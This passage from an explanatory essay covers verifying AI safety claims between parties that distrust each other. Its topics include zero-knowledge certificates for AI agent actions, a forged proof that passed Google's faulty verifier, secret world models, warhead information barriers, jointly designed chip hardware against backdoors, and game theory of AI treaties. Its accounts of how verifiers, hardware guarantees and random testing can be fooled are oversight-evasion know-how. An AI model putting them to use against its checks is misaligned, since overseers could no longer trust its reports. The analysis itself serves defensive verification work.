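A long list of conditions can be combined into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the neighbour tests them at a point chosen at random from 10⁷⁶ possibilities, the chance of missing a difference is at most

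10⁶ ÷ 10⁷⁶ = 10⁻⁷⁰

The town masks its answers with random numbers, so the test reveals nothing about the contents of the envelope.

Gabbay proposes that AI agents attach a certificate of this kind to each important action, as a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code. Gabbay stresses that the certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the software translating it into algebra was free of bugs. The proposal leaves benchmarks to future work.

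Others have measured the cost for proofs in Lean. An earlier Stanford project, zkPi, covered part of Lean's logic with equations that its developers had designed by hand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, covered all of it by running the existing checker nanoda inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove it ran a program correctly. The result identifies the exact checker and theorem, so nobody can substitute a doctored checker. For the theorem that n + 0 = 0 + n, their measurements were:

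| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Check the proof normally | 2.3 milliseconds |
| Produce the zero-knowledge version | 1,144 seconds (19 minutes) |
| Check the zero-knowledge version | 274 milliseconds |

For a trivial theorem, producing the zero-knowledge version took about 500,000 times as long as checking the ordinary proof. That would use most of the half hour the town has for each battery plan. Much of the time went on a final step that takes the same amount of work regardless of the proof's length, and faster hardware would help. Wang and colleagues could also produce a version without the secrecy in 105 seconds.

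Specialised methods can be faster. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps the system secret but publishes the specification and the certificate. Suppose the specification requires that a device trying to connect to a network never waits forever. The certificate gives every state a non-negative whole number that never rises as the system runs and falls each time the device waits. Such a number can't keep falling forever, so the waiting has to end. The zero-knowledge proof shows that every move the secret system can make follows this pattern.

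Their general method handled systems with up to about 4,000 states in two hours. A second method reached about two million states, but only for systems described by simple linear rules. For a model of DHCP, the protocol that assigns network addresses, producing the proof took 15 minutes or more and checking it took about two minutes. The town's equation for the line is linear too, but its specification involves probabilities, which neither method covers.

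Berrang and colleagues warn that the published specification and certificate can reveal the secret system. In the extreme case, only one system would fit them, and anyone could work out what it was. How to choose specifications and certificates that avoid this remains an open problem in their paper. Their proof also covers only the system in the envelope, so the neighbour still needs attestation to find out whether that system is the one controlling the battery.

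### A forged proof that passed

Zero-knowledge proofs also add software that every party must trust. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption. It kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit worked. Within weeks the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better circuit, as it describes in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The forged proof showed a circuit with none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's needed at least 2.1 million. Google's unpatched verification code accepted the forgery.

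The cryptography had worked. The faults were memory-safety and logic errors in the program that checked the secret circuit, so the proof showed only that a faulty program had accepted something. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. But Trail of Bits points out that nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine advance by looking at the proof. If Google had published the circuit, experts could have counted the operations themselves.

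Google and Wang's team both used a virtual machine called SP1. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1 had faults, since corrected, that might have let a malicious prover produce invalid proofs. A neighbour that accepts zero-knowledge proofs therefore has to trust much more than a checker of a few hundred lines.

The secrecy may not last either. Researchers reproduced and improved Google's circuits within two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). The town should probably use zero-knowledge proofs only for the parts it has to hide, and let the neighbour check the rest in the ordinary way.

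### Why a secret world model is different

Hiding the battery software does little harm to the guarantee if the specification and the world model are public. Whatever the software looks like, the neighbour knows what it will do in a model that the neighbour has read. Hiding the world model is much worse, because the neighbour then learns only this:

There is a model in which the probability of an overload is at most 1 in 10,000.

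That is true of a model in which demand never goes above 50 megawatts. It is also true of a model whose assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. The proof could be flawless and still give the neighbour no information about the real line.

The town could publish the assumptions that matter most and hide the rest. For example, it could reveal the ceiling on demand but not the locations of its substations. It could also prove facts about the hidden part. Suppose the town commits to its model, and the neighbour then sends five years of readings from its meter at the border. The town could prove in zero knowledge that its model allows for every one of those readings. It couldn't have adjusted the model to fit them, because it committed to the model before receiving them.

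This would expose a model that was too optimistic about the past, but not one that left out next year's data centre. Somebody has to read the model to notice that omission, and the town may refuse to let a foreign engineer do so.

### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. To confirm that a state is dismantling its nuclear warheads, they need evidence that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. A detailed measurement of its radiation would be good evidence but could also reveal how the weapon works. One solution is an information barrier, a box of electronics that takes the measurement and displays only a green or red light. The state fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that somebody has rigged it to show green.

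Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working on this in 2007 in the UK–Norway Initiative. Neither side could fully trust a box the other had built alone, so they designed one together and kept it simple enough for both to examine. When they rehearsed an inspection in 2009, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, the British played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

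Joint design doesn't guarantee that the box in the room matches the drawings. After a measurement, the box might have stored secrets, so the host won't let the inspectors take it away and dismantle it. Random selection lets them check other boxes instead. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes that are meant to be identical, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and dismantle the other nine. Assume also that they can recognise a rigged box. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors use it and a 9 in 10 chance that they find it. If the host has rigged two or more, they are certain to find at least one.

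The rehearsals suggested that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement without learning its secrets. But a green light shows only that an object has the property both sides agreed to measure. Other objects may have that property too, so the light doesn't prove that the host has presented a real warhead. The neighbour would have the same problem with a secret world model. The two governments could jointly build a box that read the town's model and showed green if the proof was valid, but they would first have to agree on what makes a model acceptable.

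### Hardware for rival states

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply both ideas to AI chips. They consider existing commercial designs too weak for high-stakes agreements, partly because manufacturers rush to release new chips. Rivals could instead design the device together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor.

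If they can't cooperate even that far, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. A backdoor in one chip would achieve little, and other countries could trust the device as long as they didn't expect the two blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost.

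The part that compares the two outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The design would also let either bloc shut the device down by making its own chip disagree. In the town, the neighbour could force the battery onto its backup rule at any time, and might do so to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factories, and one finished device in every 1,000 would go through exhaustive testing. If someone had tampered with n devices, the probability of testing at least one of them would be

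1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detecting tampering is 63 percent if 1,000 devices have been altered but only 0.1 percent if one has. Random testing would therefore work fairly well against a state that secretly altered enough chips to train a large model. It would do almost nothing against a state that needed only one altered device, which Aarne and Petrie say may be enough to steal a powerful model. A gatekeeper for a power line might also be a single device, so the neighbour would do better to copy the warhead inspectors by ordering ten and taking nine apart.

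### Would proofs help rival states agree?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs can help states coordinate without trusting each other. For example, a state could prove that a computing cluster had used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model, without revealing anything else about the training. If it relied on ordinary safety tests instead, it would have to share far more sensitive information to be believed.

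A shared proof is convincing for claims that are narrow and easy to define. Both sides can count computation the same way, for example, although they still need hardware they can trust to do it. A shared proof is less convincing for a claim that an AI won't cause a disaster, because two states negotiating a treaty would first have to agree on a world model, which could be as hard as agreeing on the treaty itself.

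Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to ask when states would keep to an agreement. They found that it could be stable if:

- states think that developing AI without coordination has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe
- a state that cheats has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, because the others soon find out
- states don't consider winning much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power.

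A rough calculation shows why these figures go together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth about

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

so at these values a state would gain almost nothing by cheating. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50 percent, cheating would be worth only 0.68. Proofs and trustworthy hardware can lower that chance, but they can't make a government believe that AI is dangerous, or stop it from wanting to dominate its rivals.

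The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 judged that timely consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. But that September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

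António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called that month for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Six countries and ten companies also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China didn't. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

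These talks make some kind of agreement more likely than it seemed in May, but they don't yet contradict the thesis. None of the published commitments mentions gatekeepers or a shared safety specification. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. A proof needs a written specification, and the two governments hadn't published this agreement even in ordinary language. They would also have to define "involved", which could otherwise include a person who approves a hundred targets a minute.

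The hardware could take years to develop, so if states wait for a treaty before starting, the treaty may have nothing to rely on. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a few prototypes would allow useful exercises. Britain and Norway began that way, using a cobalt source, though no treaty required them to inspect anything. Two governments that share a power line could do the same with a battery, since a failed experiment would cause a blackout at worst.
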